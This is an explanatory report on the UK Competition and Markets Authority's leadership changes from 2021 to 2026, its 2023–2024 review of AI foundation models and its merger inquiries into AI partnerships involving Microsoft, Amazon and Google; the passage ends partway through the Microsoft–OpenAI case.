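# The leaders of the UK Competition and Markets Authority and its work on AI foundation models

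## The Competition and Markets Authority and its leaders, 2021 to 2026

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's competition and consumer protection regulator. It is a government department but works independently of ministers. Since 2023 its work has included foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are a well-known example.

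The CMA can use four general powers on the companies that build foundation models and the large technology firms that invest in them, but it has no AI statute to enforce. Merger control lets it review takeovers and some smaller deals, and block those that would harm competition. In a market investigation, it examines a whole market without accusing any one firm of breaking the law, and can order changes. Under consumer law, it acts against misleading selling and unfair contract terms, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine offenders directly. The digital markets rules, in force since January 2025, let it designate a firm with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity as having strategic market status, and then set rules specific to that firm. The power to fine directly and the digital markets rules both come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024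 (DMCC Act).

### Who decides what

The chair leads the board, which sets the strategy. The chief executive runs the organisation day to day, and the executive directors under her each head a line of work, such as mergers, consumer protection or digital markets. A group from a panel of independent experts, rather than the board or the executives, decides each in-depth merger case, known as phase 2. The panel also decides market investigations. The CMA's *Competition and Markets Authority* page lists Martin Coleman as panel chair, and he also sits on the board.

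Ministers choose the chair, who has little control over individual cases. Doug Gurr, chair since January 2025, told MPs in February 2026 that the law bars him from any part in the panel's decisions (Business and Trade Committee, *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, hearing transcript, 2026). In digital markets, by contrast, the board considers which investigation might come next, and a committee of the board, most of whose members must by law be non-executives, looks at each case. Gurr had not sat on any of those committees, but they must take account of guidance from the full board, which he chairs. A new chair therefore has very little influence over a merger already before the panel, but rather more over which technology firms the CMA investigates under its newest rules.

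### Cardell, Hayter and Bokkerink

Sarah Cardell became the CMA's general counsel in 2013, the year before it began operating. She became interim chief executive in 2022 and was appointed permanently that December. Most of the CMA's AI work has happened under her. In April 2024 she publicly warned that a few large technology firms might come to dominate foundation models.

Marcus Bokkerink, a former management consultant, became chair in September 2022. When he left, ministers credited him with forming a new board, bringing in Cardell as chief executive and uniting the organisation behind a single strategy.

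Will Hayter is the third CMA leader who matters for AI. From 2021 he ran the Digital Markets Unit, the part of the CMA that handles the special rules for the most powerful digital firms. The unit had no such rules to apply for more than three years, because Parliament had not yet passed the DMCC Act. In January 2024 the CMA announced his promotion to Executive Director for Digital Markets from 1 February. In that post he sat on the board and reported directly to Cardell.

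That July the CMA (2024) appointed three senior directors to work under Hayter. Cat Batchelor had led the taskforce that advised the government on the design of the regime. Tania Van den Brande came from Ofcom, the communications regulator, where her work had included a study of the cloud computing market. Euan MacMillan was already a director at the CMA. The CMA's staff structure of May 2026 still lists all three under Hayter, in a directorate called Digital Markets Regulation. In his September 2026 speech *On track*, Hayter said he was responsible for leading the regime's implementation.

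### The removal of Bokkerink

In October 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that regulation stood in the way of growth. Cardell soon announced a review of merger remedies, the conditions on which the CMA approves deals that raise competition concerns. In December the CMA approved the joint venture between the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in return for investment commitments and a price cap. ION Analytics, in *CMA chair removal heightens uncertainty around pro-growth pivot*, reported that many practitioners saw this as a new approach, because such a deal would typically have required a sale of assets, though the CMA's chief economist denied any great shift.

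On 24 December Starmer, the chancellor Rachel Reeves and the business secretary Jonathan Reynolds wrote to the CMA about making regulation support growth. Bokkerink and Cardell (2025) replied on 13 January, in *Response to correspondence from government*, that the CMA was "fully supportive". Eight days later Bokkerink left the post, a little over two years into a five-year term.

Bokkerink officially resigned, though few people outside government described his departure that way. In the government's announcement, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), Reynolds thanked him and said that ministers wanted regulators "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions". Reeves said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Bokkerink had recognised that the government had a different strategic approach and that it was time to move on. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Confirmation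 of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, described a widespread belief that ministers had forced him out, and City AM, in *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair*, called him "effectively ousted".

This followed several years of complaints about merger control. Critics most often cited Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, which the CMA opposed and then allowed after Microsoft substantially changed the terms. Ronan Scanlan, a former deputy director at the CMA, told ION Analytics that a government which feels a regulator isn't listening will eventually "change the name on the door".

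In a statement after his departure, Bokkerink defended "genuine choice, effective competition, a level playing field" under an independent authority as essential to growth. He also warned against the CMA becoming "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests". An MP later read those words to Bokkerink's successor.

The choice of successor drew sharper criticism than the removal. Gurr had run Amazon's UK business, and the government mentioned Amazon in its headline. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly power, called the appointment "a major strategic blunder" when a few American firms were increasing their control over AI. A competition partner at a large London law firm, speaking anonymously to ION Analytics, called the change "Davos theatre", since independent panels make the merger decisions that big companies dislike and the staff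 report to Cardell.

The anonymous partner is right about the law on mergers. The argument is weaker for digital markets, where the board helps choose the targets. It also leaves out how everyone else at the CMA was affected by seeing a chair lose the post days after promising ministers full support. No document shows that the change of chair altered the outcome of an AI case, although some critics drew that conclusion when the CMA closed its Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry six weeks later. Two more board members left during 2025. According to Sky News' *Competition watchdog hit by further board departures* (2025), the business department did not recognise the suggestion that political interference had worried the two, and the CMA said that both had other commitments.

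### The strategic steer and "national priorities"

Ministers cannot tell the CMA how to decide a case, but they can issue a strategic steer, a statement of the wider policy aims they want it to consider, and generally do so once in a Parliament. The Starmer government published a draft in February 2025, weeks after Gurr's arrival, and the final version in May. According to A&O Shearman's *UK government emphasises CMA's independence while steering it to support UK growth*, the text was largely unchanged between the two. In the steer, the government makes economic growth the "overriding national priority" and asks the CMA to act in ways that encourage investment.

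Ministers also stressed the importance of supporting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, as another law firm, BCLP, noted in *The UK's Growth Mission* (2025). The CMA is therefore supposed to help the government expand the AI industry while policing competition in it. The two aims are often compatible, because new AI companies bring both investment and competition. They conflict when the investor is one of the few firms whose market power already worries the CMA.

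The CMA's leaders quote the second half of the steer whenever anyone questions their independence. This half requires the CMA "at all times properly and independently [to] exercise its statutory functions". *Delivering impact in times of change*, a 2025 CMA speech, repeats those words. Hayter has pointed out that the steer also asks for "swift, predictable, independent and proportionate" work, and doubts that anyone would want a competition authority to behave otherwise.

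Cardell has done more than accept the steer. In a speech in early 2026 quoted by Macfarlanes, she said that the CMA was pursuing "not competition for its own sake, but in service of national priorities". She and Gurr wrote in the foreword to the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) that the clear end goal of promoting competition and protecting consumers was economic growth and household prosperity, and that the steer acknowledged the CMA's statutory independence. She is putting this into practice through a programme she calls the 4Ps: pace, predictability, proportionality and process.

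Her position is coherent. The government sets economic policy, the CMA chooses its work with that policy in mind, and officials or panels then decide each case on the law and the evidence. But this makes competition a means to growth. A regulator that sees it that way has a reason to hold back whenever another route to growth looks quicker, and it can do so by not opening a case, a decision no court or panel will review. However, the CMA's statutory duties have not changed, and enforcement has not collapsed. *The role of modern competition policy in an uncertain world*, a CMA speech that responds to the charge of retreat, points out that 2025 was the authority's second-highest year for competition fines.

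### Gurr before Parliament

Gurr worked at McKinsey, at Asda and in the civil service before joining Amazon in 2011. He was president of Amazon China, ran the UK business from 2016 to 2020, and then became director of the Natural History Museum, a job he has kept. He also chairs the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

Doug Gurr's permanent appointment took five days. Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, named him as the preferred candidate on 23 February 2026, in *Doug Gurr selected as preferred candidate for Chair of CMA*, and praised the CMA's "key role" in the government's growth agenda. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned him on 24 February, in a hearing that did not bind ministers, and published its report on 26 February. The government announced his five-year term on 27 February, in *Doug Gurr confirmed as the new Chair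 of the CMA* (2026).

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, began by listing his concerns about the CMA. He said it had grown from about 650 staff to more than 1,200 over ten years while competition in the economy weakened. Ministers had in effect removed its previous chair, and it had vetoed no merger in the past year, for the first time since 2017. Gurr replied that the CMA had blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one already in 2026, and that these numbers were too small to read much into. That seems a fair but incomplete answer. Macfarlanes adds that in September 2025 the CMA confirmed an earlier ban after reconsidering the case.

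Amazon took up much of the session. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, asked Gurr to recall the company's disputes with the CMA, and Gurr named one, over its minority stake in the delivery firm Deliveroo. Maynard then listed others: an inquiry by the CMA's predecessor into pricing terms, investigations of Amazon's marketplace and of fake reviews, the cloud computing inquiry and, as a minor item, the review of Amazon's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic. Some of these came after Gurr had left Amazon. Gurr called the challenge "reasonable and fair" and said that anyone with the digital business experience the post required would have dealt with regulators. He had sold his Amazon shares when he became interim chair.

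Byrne asked Gurr whether he would stand aside if the CMA considered Amazon for strategic market status. Gurr said, more than once, that he would look at it case by case, and that none of the advice he had received gave him a reason to recuse himself. Byrne told him that the perception would be a problem. By the end of the exchange, Gurr conceded that sitting on a committee considering Amazon would be "challenging".

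He argued that people wrongly treat independence as all or nothing. Courts, politicians or independent experts can make individual decisions, and he thought experts were the best choice, with the government's steer and parliamentary scrutiny keeping them accountable. He said there had been "absolutely no interference of any kind in individual decisions" in his first year. He also supported the government's plan to replace the independent panel, and defended the CMA's decision to accept informal commitments from Apple and Google, saying this was faster.

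Gurr's most revealing answer was about growth. A mathematician by training, he described the CMA's task as a constrained optimisation problem, in which it should get as much business investment as possible within two absolute limits, no harm to competition and no harm to consumers. Yuan Yang, an MP on the Treasury Committee, pointed out that if the limits only forbid making things worse, the formula treats today's level of competition as good enough. Gurr replied that the CMA needed to do more, especially for consumers. That was the right answer, but it doesn't follow from his formula, which only requires the CMA not to damage competition while it maximises investment.

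The Business and Trade Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate for the Chair* (2026) accepted that Gurr had the competence and independence for the post, but expressed reservations. The committee asked ministers to state in the steer that the pursuit of growth must not lead to concentrated markets, to reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions, to make clear that they expected rigorous use of the DMCC Act, and to consider requiring Gurr to recuse himself from any decision on Amazon's strategic market status.

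The MPs also criticised how Gurr was recruited. Yan (2026) reported in *Inside ex-Amazon Exec's Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog* that 27 people applied and that the assessment panel, which included the CMA's senior independent director, found only Gurr appointable. The committee called this "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process".

Ministers went ahead a day later. "We do not accept these criticisms," a department spokesperson told Yan, adding that the government had reaffirmed the CMA's independence. The Secretary of State answered the committee formally on 24 March, in a letter that MPs published in April. The hearing did lead Gurr to tell the committee, in a letter of 4 March, that he would take no part in the board's decision that month on whether to prioritise an investigation of cloud services, a market led by Amazon and Microsoft. He maintained that no actual conflict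 could arise.

Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College Business School, told Yan that "recusal addresses narrow conflicts, not broader influence". He was concerned about the chair's influence over the CMA's priorities and its appetite for intervention. Gurr's assurance about interference does not answer this objection, because it covers individual decisions, while Valletti's concern is which cases the CMA takes up. Kip Meek, who had led the panel's cloud inquiry, left a year early, in January 2026, citing the CMA's lack of progress on cloud and his fears for its independence. Hayter replied in September that Meek had since called the CMA's overall approach to cloud "perfectly sensible and pragmatic".

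### Staff and ministers in 2026

A regulator can also hold back because it has too few staff. *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers* (Menon, 2026) used freedom of information figures to show that the Digital Markets Unit's staff had fallen by 16% since the start of 2025. Macfarlanes puts the remaining headcount at 62, compared with the 200 originally planned. Together, these figures imply that the unit had about 74 people when the new rules took effect, and fewer once it had three designations of Apple and Google to follow up.

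The rest of the CMA was shrinking too. Menon (2026) reported in *Workforce at UK CMA shrinks 14% amid exit program* that the CMA's full-time equivalent workforce fell by 14%, from 1,145 to 988, in the year to November 2025. A budgeting error from before Gurr's time had forced cuts, and the CMA offered staff voluntary exits. The unit shrank by a similar percentage, so the general cuts probably account for most of its loss. Managers did not shield the unit from the cuts, but they do not seem to have singled it out.

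Three weeks before the unit's figures came out, Gurr told MPs that he saw no brain drain and did not want to ask for more money. He said the CMA should ask whether 10 people could achieve 80% of what 20 could, and do it faster. In his September speech, Hayter defended what his team had delivered but did not discuss the team's size.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and brought Jonathan Reynolds, the minister who had replaced Bokkerink, back to the business brief. Burnham merged the business and science departments, so Reynolds's new title is Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (*Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). The Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, urged ministers to write a new steer and give the CMA clear political backing to act boldly against large technology firms. According to Menon's *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach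 to UK competition policy* (2026), Reynolds kept the old steer.

The CMA's own leadership stayed the same. Gurr and Cardell signed a joint foreword on public procurement in September, and Cardell was still writing for the CMA in late November, in *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (2026). Gurr's term runs until early 2031.

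## The review of AI foundation models, 2023 to 2024

Cardell and Bokkerink launched the CMA's review of foundation models on 4 May 2023. That March, the government had published a white paper on AI that asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields. Cardell and Bokkerink also justified the review from the history of the internet, arguing in their foreword to the launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), that a burst of new companies and products can end in concentrated market power if there are no clear conditions for competition and consumer protection.

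The CMA examined how hard it is for a new company to develop a foundation model, how these models will affect competition in other markets, such as search and office software, and what risks consumers face, especially from false or misleading output. It left artificial general intelligence, jobs, copyright, data protection and online safety to other bodies. It also ruled out a detailed study of the chip supply, a decision it partly reversed a year later.

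Outsiders had four weeks to send their views. CMA staff also read published research, sent short requests for information and held meetings. By September 2023 they had heard from more than 70 contributors, including model developers, businesses that used the models, consumer groups and academics. The CMA listed the later rounds in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024): meetings with more than 30 contributors about its proposals, a workshop for 45 people from universities and civil society, talks in the United States, and a last round with about 20 contributors in 2024. Most of this evidence is anonymous, typically attributed to "one stakeholder", so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from a start-up or from a company with a cloud business to protect.

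### From chips to products

In its first full report, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA explained how companies make and sell foundation models. Developers train models on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and they need hundreds or thousands at a time. Meta used 2,048 of them for 21 days to train its LLaMA model. Nvidia was the main supplier, and the press reported waits of up to a year for its H100 chip. Few developers own enough chips, so most rent computing power from cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

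Data for the first stage of training came mostly from the public web. The CMA was more worried about private data, which might become necessary later. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, highlights the CMA's point that firms active at several stages of the chain may have easier access to private data, such as records of how people use social media. By April 2024 developers were signing deals with publishers and online forums, including OpenAI's with Axel Springer and Google's with Reddit, but the CMA knew of no single source that every developer needed.

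Skilled researchers were scarce too, and OpenAI reportedly offered some of Google's staff pay packages worth $10 million. One contributor told the CMA that the best engineers choose an employer for its resources. If so, expertise is hardly a separate barrier, because the best engineers will go to firms that already have the chips and the data.

With these inputs, a developer pre-trains a model on a very large body of data. It may then fine-tune the model on a smaller set, to specialise it or to bring its behaviour closer to what users expect. The developer can release the result as an open model, which others can download and adapt, or keep it closed and sell access. In 2024 the CMA added release to its diagram as a separate stage, partly because the cloud companies had built marketplaces for models. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, offered models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral alongside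 Amazon's own. Finally, businesses build the models into products such as search engines, office software and phone apps.

The same few companies operated at most of these stages. In a speech in Washington on 11 April 2024, *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, Cardell showed a chart that divided the chain into nine parts. Google was active in eight of them, all except social media, and Microsoft in seven.

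### Seven principles, then six

Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models and Guiding Principles* (2023) quotes a warning from the CMA's first conclusions that weak competition, or developers who disregarded consumer law, could expose people to false information and AI-enabled fraud. To help prevent this, the CMA proposed seven principles in September 2023: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. It said they were not "the finished article" and asked for comments.

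In April 2024 the CMA confirmed six principles, having merged flexibility into choice because it decided that both served the same aim. Flexibility had meant being able to switch between models or use several at once, and choice had meant that businesses had enough options for how to use models.

| Principle | What firms should do |
|---|---|
| Access | Leave data, computing power and expertise available to other developers, without undue restrictions |
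| Diversity | Help sustain a range of business models and types of model, both open and closed |
| Choice | Let businesses and consumers decide how to use models, and switch without getting locked in |
| Fair dealing | Win customers on quality, without anti-competitive bundling or favouring of their own products, and without using partnerships to escape competition |
| Transparency | Tell users when a service runs on a foundation model and what its limits are, and give businesses that build on a model the information they need |
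| Accountability | Take responsibility for the parts of the supply chain they control, and protect consumers |

The accountability principle was a response to some businesses that had already argued they were not responsible for what the AI tools on their own websites told customers.

None of the six principles is binding, and the CMA only "urges" firms to follow them. Some overlap with existing law, so a company that misleads its customers or bundles products anti-competitively may still face enforcement. Diversity has the least legal backing because it describes a healthy market, which no single firm can bring about by changing its own conduct.

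### The market in April 2024

The CMA published a short update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), on the day of Cardell's speech, and the technical report followed five days later. Using a list kept at Stanford University, the CMA counted more than 330 known foundation models worldwide, over 120 of them released since its September report. Ofcom had found that 31% of UK adults and 79% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a generative AI tool. About 15% of businesses used some form of AI. Many people still regarded OpenAI's GPT-4 as a leading model, although Google and Anthropic claimed that their models matched or beat it on some tests.

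The number of models is weak evidence of competition. Many are experiments that will never earn anything. The CMA also admitted in 2023 that it could find no systematic figures on users, usage or revenue that would show who led the market.

The CMA identified more than 90 partnerships since 2019 between six large firms (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) and companies that develop foundation models, use them, or supply data and tools for them. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. The count is broad because the CMA included any relationship that either company publicly called a partnership or collaboration. It ranges from Microsoft's multibillion-dollar backing of OpenAI to agreements that put a developer's model in a cloud company's catalogue. The links between the deals are more informative than the total, because several of the six had often backed the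 same start-up, as Microsoft and Nvidia did with Inflection.

### Three ways to extend market power

Cardell told her Washington audience that when the work began "we were curious", and that the CMA now had "real concerns" because it had seen a few established firms spread along the whole supply chain. She thought these firms might have the means and the motive to shape the new market, because they controlled things that other developers needed and AI threatened some of their profitable businesses.

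The CMA's first concern was that companies controlling key inputs could restrict access to them. A cloud company that develops models, or has a partner that does, might limit a rival developer's access to its chips. The rival would then have a weaker model or none, which would protect the cloud company's position in models as well as products that a good rival model could threaten, such as its search engine or office software. Cardell had a similar concern about staff. She said that hiring was a normal part of competition, but that it would be damaging if challengers could no longer recruit the few people able to build these models, and that some hiring arrangements might have much the same result as buying a company. Microsoft had just hired Inflection's chief executive and other staff.

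The CMA's main example of control over the routes to customers was Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft used its own models and OpenAI's in this assistant, and built it into Office, Windows and the search engine Bing. Word users therefore come across Copilot without looking for it. The developer of a better assistant has to persuade them to go elsewhere, and may depend on Microsoft for how well its product works with Word. The CMA accepted that building AI into familiar products can bring innovation and efficiency, but it was concerned that pre-installation, bundling and poor compatibility could decide which model people use, regardless of quality.

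The CMA also described a feedback loop, in which a popular product collects data that helps improve the model behind it. The evidence for this was mixed. One contributor said it could not currently retrain its model on users' feedback, and that doing so would be very expensive.

Partnerships can combine both kinds of control. A developer that is short of chips and money gets them from a large firm, which may receive exclusive or favourable use of the model in return. The developer remains a separate company, but the large firm has gained influence over a possible competitor and a new product to put in front of its existing customers. The CMA acknowledged that such deals may be essential to independent developers. It said it would worry more when

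- one partner had power over a critical input,
- the models were highly capable,
- one partner had power in the markets where businesses would use the models, or
- one partner gained influence over how the other developed or deployed them.

The CMA named a legal tool for each concern. A market investigation of cloud computing was already under way. Mobile systems, search and office software were candidates for the digital markets powers then before Parliament, and the CMA later turned to search and business software. It promised to make more use of merger control for partnerships, which led to the inquiries of 2024 and 2025. It already knew that some deals would fall outside the merger rules, and it suspected that companies had structured some of them that way on purpose.

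### Objections and answers

A sceptic could use much of the CMA's own evidence to argue that its work on foundation models came too early. Developers were releasing about 20 models a month, smaller models needed fewer chips, and Nvidia's competitors were announcing new products. Some businesses had said in 2023 that they found it fairly easy to switch between models. The CMA also described all three risks in terms of what firms "could" or "may" do.

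Cardell answered that competition authorities "almost certainly" could or should have seen the threat from large digital platforms sooner and responded faster. Technology markets can tip quickly towards one winner, and she did not want to wait for that to happen again. This is a good reason to study a market early, particularly when the result is a set of non-binding principles, but a weaker reason to block a deal or impose rules, because AI may not develop as search and social media did.

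Voluntary principles can also be criticised as too soft. The law firm Linklaters raised this question in the title of *Carrot beats stick*, its commentary on the first report. The CMA answered that it hoped to guide the market through cooperation but was "ready to intervene where necessary". It also reported strong support for principles among the people it consulted. *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from Meta's policy programme Open Loop, likewise welcomed the CMA's "collaborative approach".

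Such praise should count for little, because large technology firms have good reason to prefer principles to binding rules. A better test is whether companies changed their behaviour. In September 2023 the CMA promised to report on how firms had adopted the principles. The technical report covers contributors' opinions at length and mentions some relevant company practices, but it does not give a firm-by-firm account of adoption. The principles were useful mainly as notice of what the CMA would look for when it used its legal powers.

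Another objection concerns AI safety. The CMA wants open models to survive because they help smaller firms compete, but criminals can also download them and remove their safeguards. The CMA acknowledged this tension in 2023 and accepted that wider regulation might be needed if competition did not produce enough investment in safety. But it was wary of heavy regulation, because rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow would protect those firms from challengers. Cardell noted that the same firms were heavily involved in work on AI safety standards. She also argued that having many models, with appropriate safeguards, would help to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This is persuasive for a fault in one widely used model, but having many models does not help much against someone who deliberately misuses an open one.

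### The promised follow-ups and the market in 2026

At the end of its April 2024 papers, the CMA promised a paper on AI chips and a joint statement on foundation models with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. It also planned consumer research with other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, and a general update in autumn 2024.

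None of the four appears on the review's web page, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023). On 10 December 2025 its timetable still ended with the technical report of 16 April 2024. The ICO or the forum could have published the joint statement or the consumer research elsewhere, but that page was the natural place for the autumn update, so its absence is stronger evidence that the update was never published. The CMA now says there that it "may publish further AI updates externally from time to time". It also says that its monitoring of AI covers investment, productivity and growth as well as competition and consumers, which fits the priorities ministers have since given it.

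The chip paper is the most important of the four. The CMA's concern about inputs begins with chips, and in the technical report it repeatedly left its evidence on them for this paper. Without it, the public case on inputs is weakest on chips, where evidence matters most.

By late 2026 no single firm had come to dominate the market for models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the highest scores in a comparison the CMA published in September 2023, and the same three lead today. But Google is one of the six firms the CMA was concerned about, and by 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were getting computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

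Open models have also survived, although in 2024 the CMA questioned how independent they were. Many of the most capable ones came from well-funded firms, and the CMA's main examples from large technology companies were Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Mistral, a French start-up, had released its first models openly but put its newest ones under paid licences.

Test scores measure how good the models are, so they are little help in judging who controls access to customers. A developer whose model scores best on every test can still struggle to reach people whose office software already includes another one.

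## The merger inquiries into AI partnerships, 2023 to 2025

In December 2023 the CMA began asking whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which put OpenAI's models in Microsoft's office software, was legally a merger. By March 2025 it had asked the same about four other deals between large technology firms and AI developers. It found that only one of the five deals was a merger, Microsoft's hiring of almost everyone at the start-up Inflection, and cleared it. CMA officials decided all five cases at phase 1, so none reached the independent panel.

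### The legal test

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can rule on whether a deal harms competition only if the deal is a "relevant merger situation". For that, one company must have gained control over another, or over part of its business. There are three levels of control:

- material influence, the ability to materially influence the other company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market
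- de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice without owning a majority
- full legal control, through a controlling interest

A company that moves to a higher level of control over another counts as gaining control again. There is no fixed shareholding threshold for material influence. Officials weigh votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts together, and look at how the relationship works in practice.

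The deal must also be large enough in the UK. In 2024 this meant that the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or that the two companies together supplied or bought at least 25% of some product or service and the deal increased their share (CMA, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI*, 2024). Macfarlanes lists a "hybrid" test that now also exists, but the CMA did not use it in any of the five cases. If a deal has already gone through, the CMA normally has four months to act, starting from completion or from when the main facts became known, whichever is later.

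The CMA considers harm only after these steps. If it sees a realistic prospect of a "substantial lessening of competition", it can refer the case to the panel for an in-depth investigation.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Not a merger | Control: no material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Harm: no realistic prospect of it |
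| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not a merger | Size: turnover and share of supply too low |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Not a merger | Control: no material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Not a merger | Control: no rise to de facto control |

### Mistral and Anthropic

Microsoft's deal with Mistral was the easiest of the five. Microsoft bought €15 million of bonds that could convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Mistral agreed to use some of Microsoft's computing power and to offer its main commercial models on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) shows that, after a period for comments, the formal inquiry opened on 16 May and closed the next day. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft welcomed the result and called investment and partnership essential to new players in AI.

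The decision is still useful because the CMA explained in it how a supply contract could give a cloud company material influence. A developer might become so dependent on one supplier that the supplier could shape its commercial policy, for example through an exclusive contract or limits on how the developer may sell its technology. Mistral was not in that position because it bought most of its computing power elsewhere, and customers could also get its models from Amazon, the data company Snowflake and Mistral itself. The law firm Weil points out that the CMA had tested the limits of material influence for years in cases about minority shareholdings, and that the AI partnerships let it consider contracts as well.

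The CMA separately examined Anthropic's two large backers, Amazon and Google. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, on terms that allowed conversion into non-voting shares. It became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for certain workloads and gained the right to be notified of any potential change of control in time to make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* leaves open whether this arrangement gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service in which the two companies had a combined share of 25%. It therefore had no power to go further and closed the case on 27 September, as reported in Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe*.

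Google's terms were similar. It held non-voting shares and convertible debt, supplied computing power and offered Anthropic's models on its own cloud platform. The CMA removed the investment amounts from its published decision, but *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (Jackson, 2024) put them at $300 million for a 10% stake in late 2022 and up to $2 billion agreed in 2023. A side letter also allowed Google to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA discovered the letter only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon.

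The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. Anthropic used Amazon as its primary cloud provider and seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one supplier. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, most of it technical.

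The CMA treated Amazon's involvement with Anthropic as a reason to doubt Google's influence. That reasoning is sound for Google alone, but overlapping stakes like these were part of the "interconnected web" that, as Fortune reported, had already worried the CMA. Merger control generally deals with one acquirer at a time, so neither Anthropic inquiry could settle how competition is affected when two of the largest cloud companies both fund and supply the same independent developer.

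### Hiring a company's staff as a merger

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's founders. Almost all of their colleagues joined Microsoft too. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. Inflection remained a separate company with a new chief executive and kept its chatbot, Pi.

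This could be a merger because the law defines an "enterprise" as the activities of a business, or part of them, so it need not be a whole company. The Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a buyer could have found separately on the open market. A buyer acquires an enterprise if it gets a combination of assets that lets it carry on some of what the seller was doing. The CMA calls this economic continuity. Its guidance already said that a group of employees and their know-how could be enough.

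Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that each person it hired from Inflection had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some staff stayed or went elsewhere. It also said that the new hires worked on Microsoft's Copilot, while Inflection still ran Pi and could license its technology to anyone. Microsoft added that recruiting from other firms is part of a competitive labour market.

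The CMA rejected this in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). AI products become obsolete quickly unless people keep developing them, so the team is the core of the business. Microsoft had acquired that team along with its shared know-how, projects and ways of working, and the team continued Inflection's consumer AI work. The CMA considered the staff and their know-how sufficient on their own, and thought the licence further supported that conclusion.

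The payment for the promise not to sue is telling because it was a condition of the job offers, and companies do not normally pay a competitor before recruiting from it. Microsoft was right that Pi stayed with Inflection, but a chatbot that has lost nearly all its developers is a weak business. The precedent stops a firm from avoiding review by hiring a whole company's staff instead of buying the company, but it would probably not cover hiring a few star researchers.

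Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. It counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found that Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of 60–70%, with Inflection contributing at most 5 percentage points. The CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it considered that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

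The CMA found little risk that the deal would harm competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was roughly as capable as many competitors and was designed to show emotional intelligence, but few people used it and competitors could copy its features. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and no potential customer who had looked at the models saw anything that made them more attractive than established offers.

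### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and a further undisclosed sum in October 2024, over $13 billion in total. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and received an exclusive licence to its technology. The licence excluded anything that counted as artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology. The companies also shared revenue.

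Both sides of the case agreed that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but it was far too late to review that. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that CMA officials had seen no reason to investigate in 2019, when AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new $10 billion agreement in February 2023. They again took no action because they thought Microsoft's level of control had not changed.

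The only question left for the CMA was whether Microsoft had since moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Microsoft therefore lost little by conceding that it had material influence, although the concession supported the CMA's decision to count ChatGPT as Microsoft's in the Inflection case. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI.

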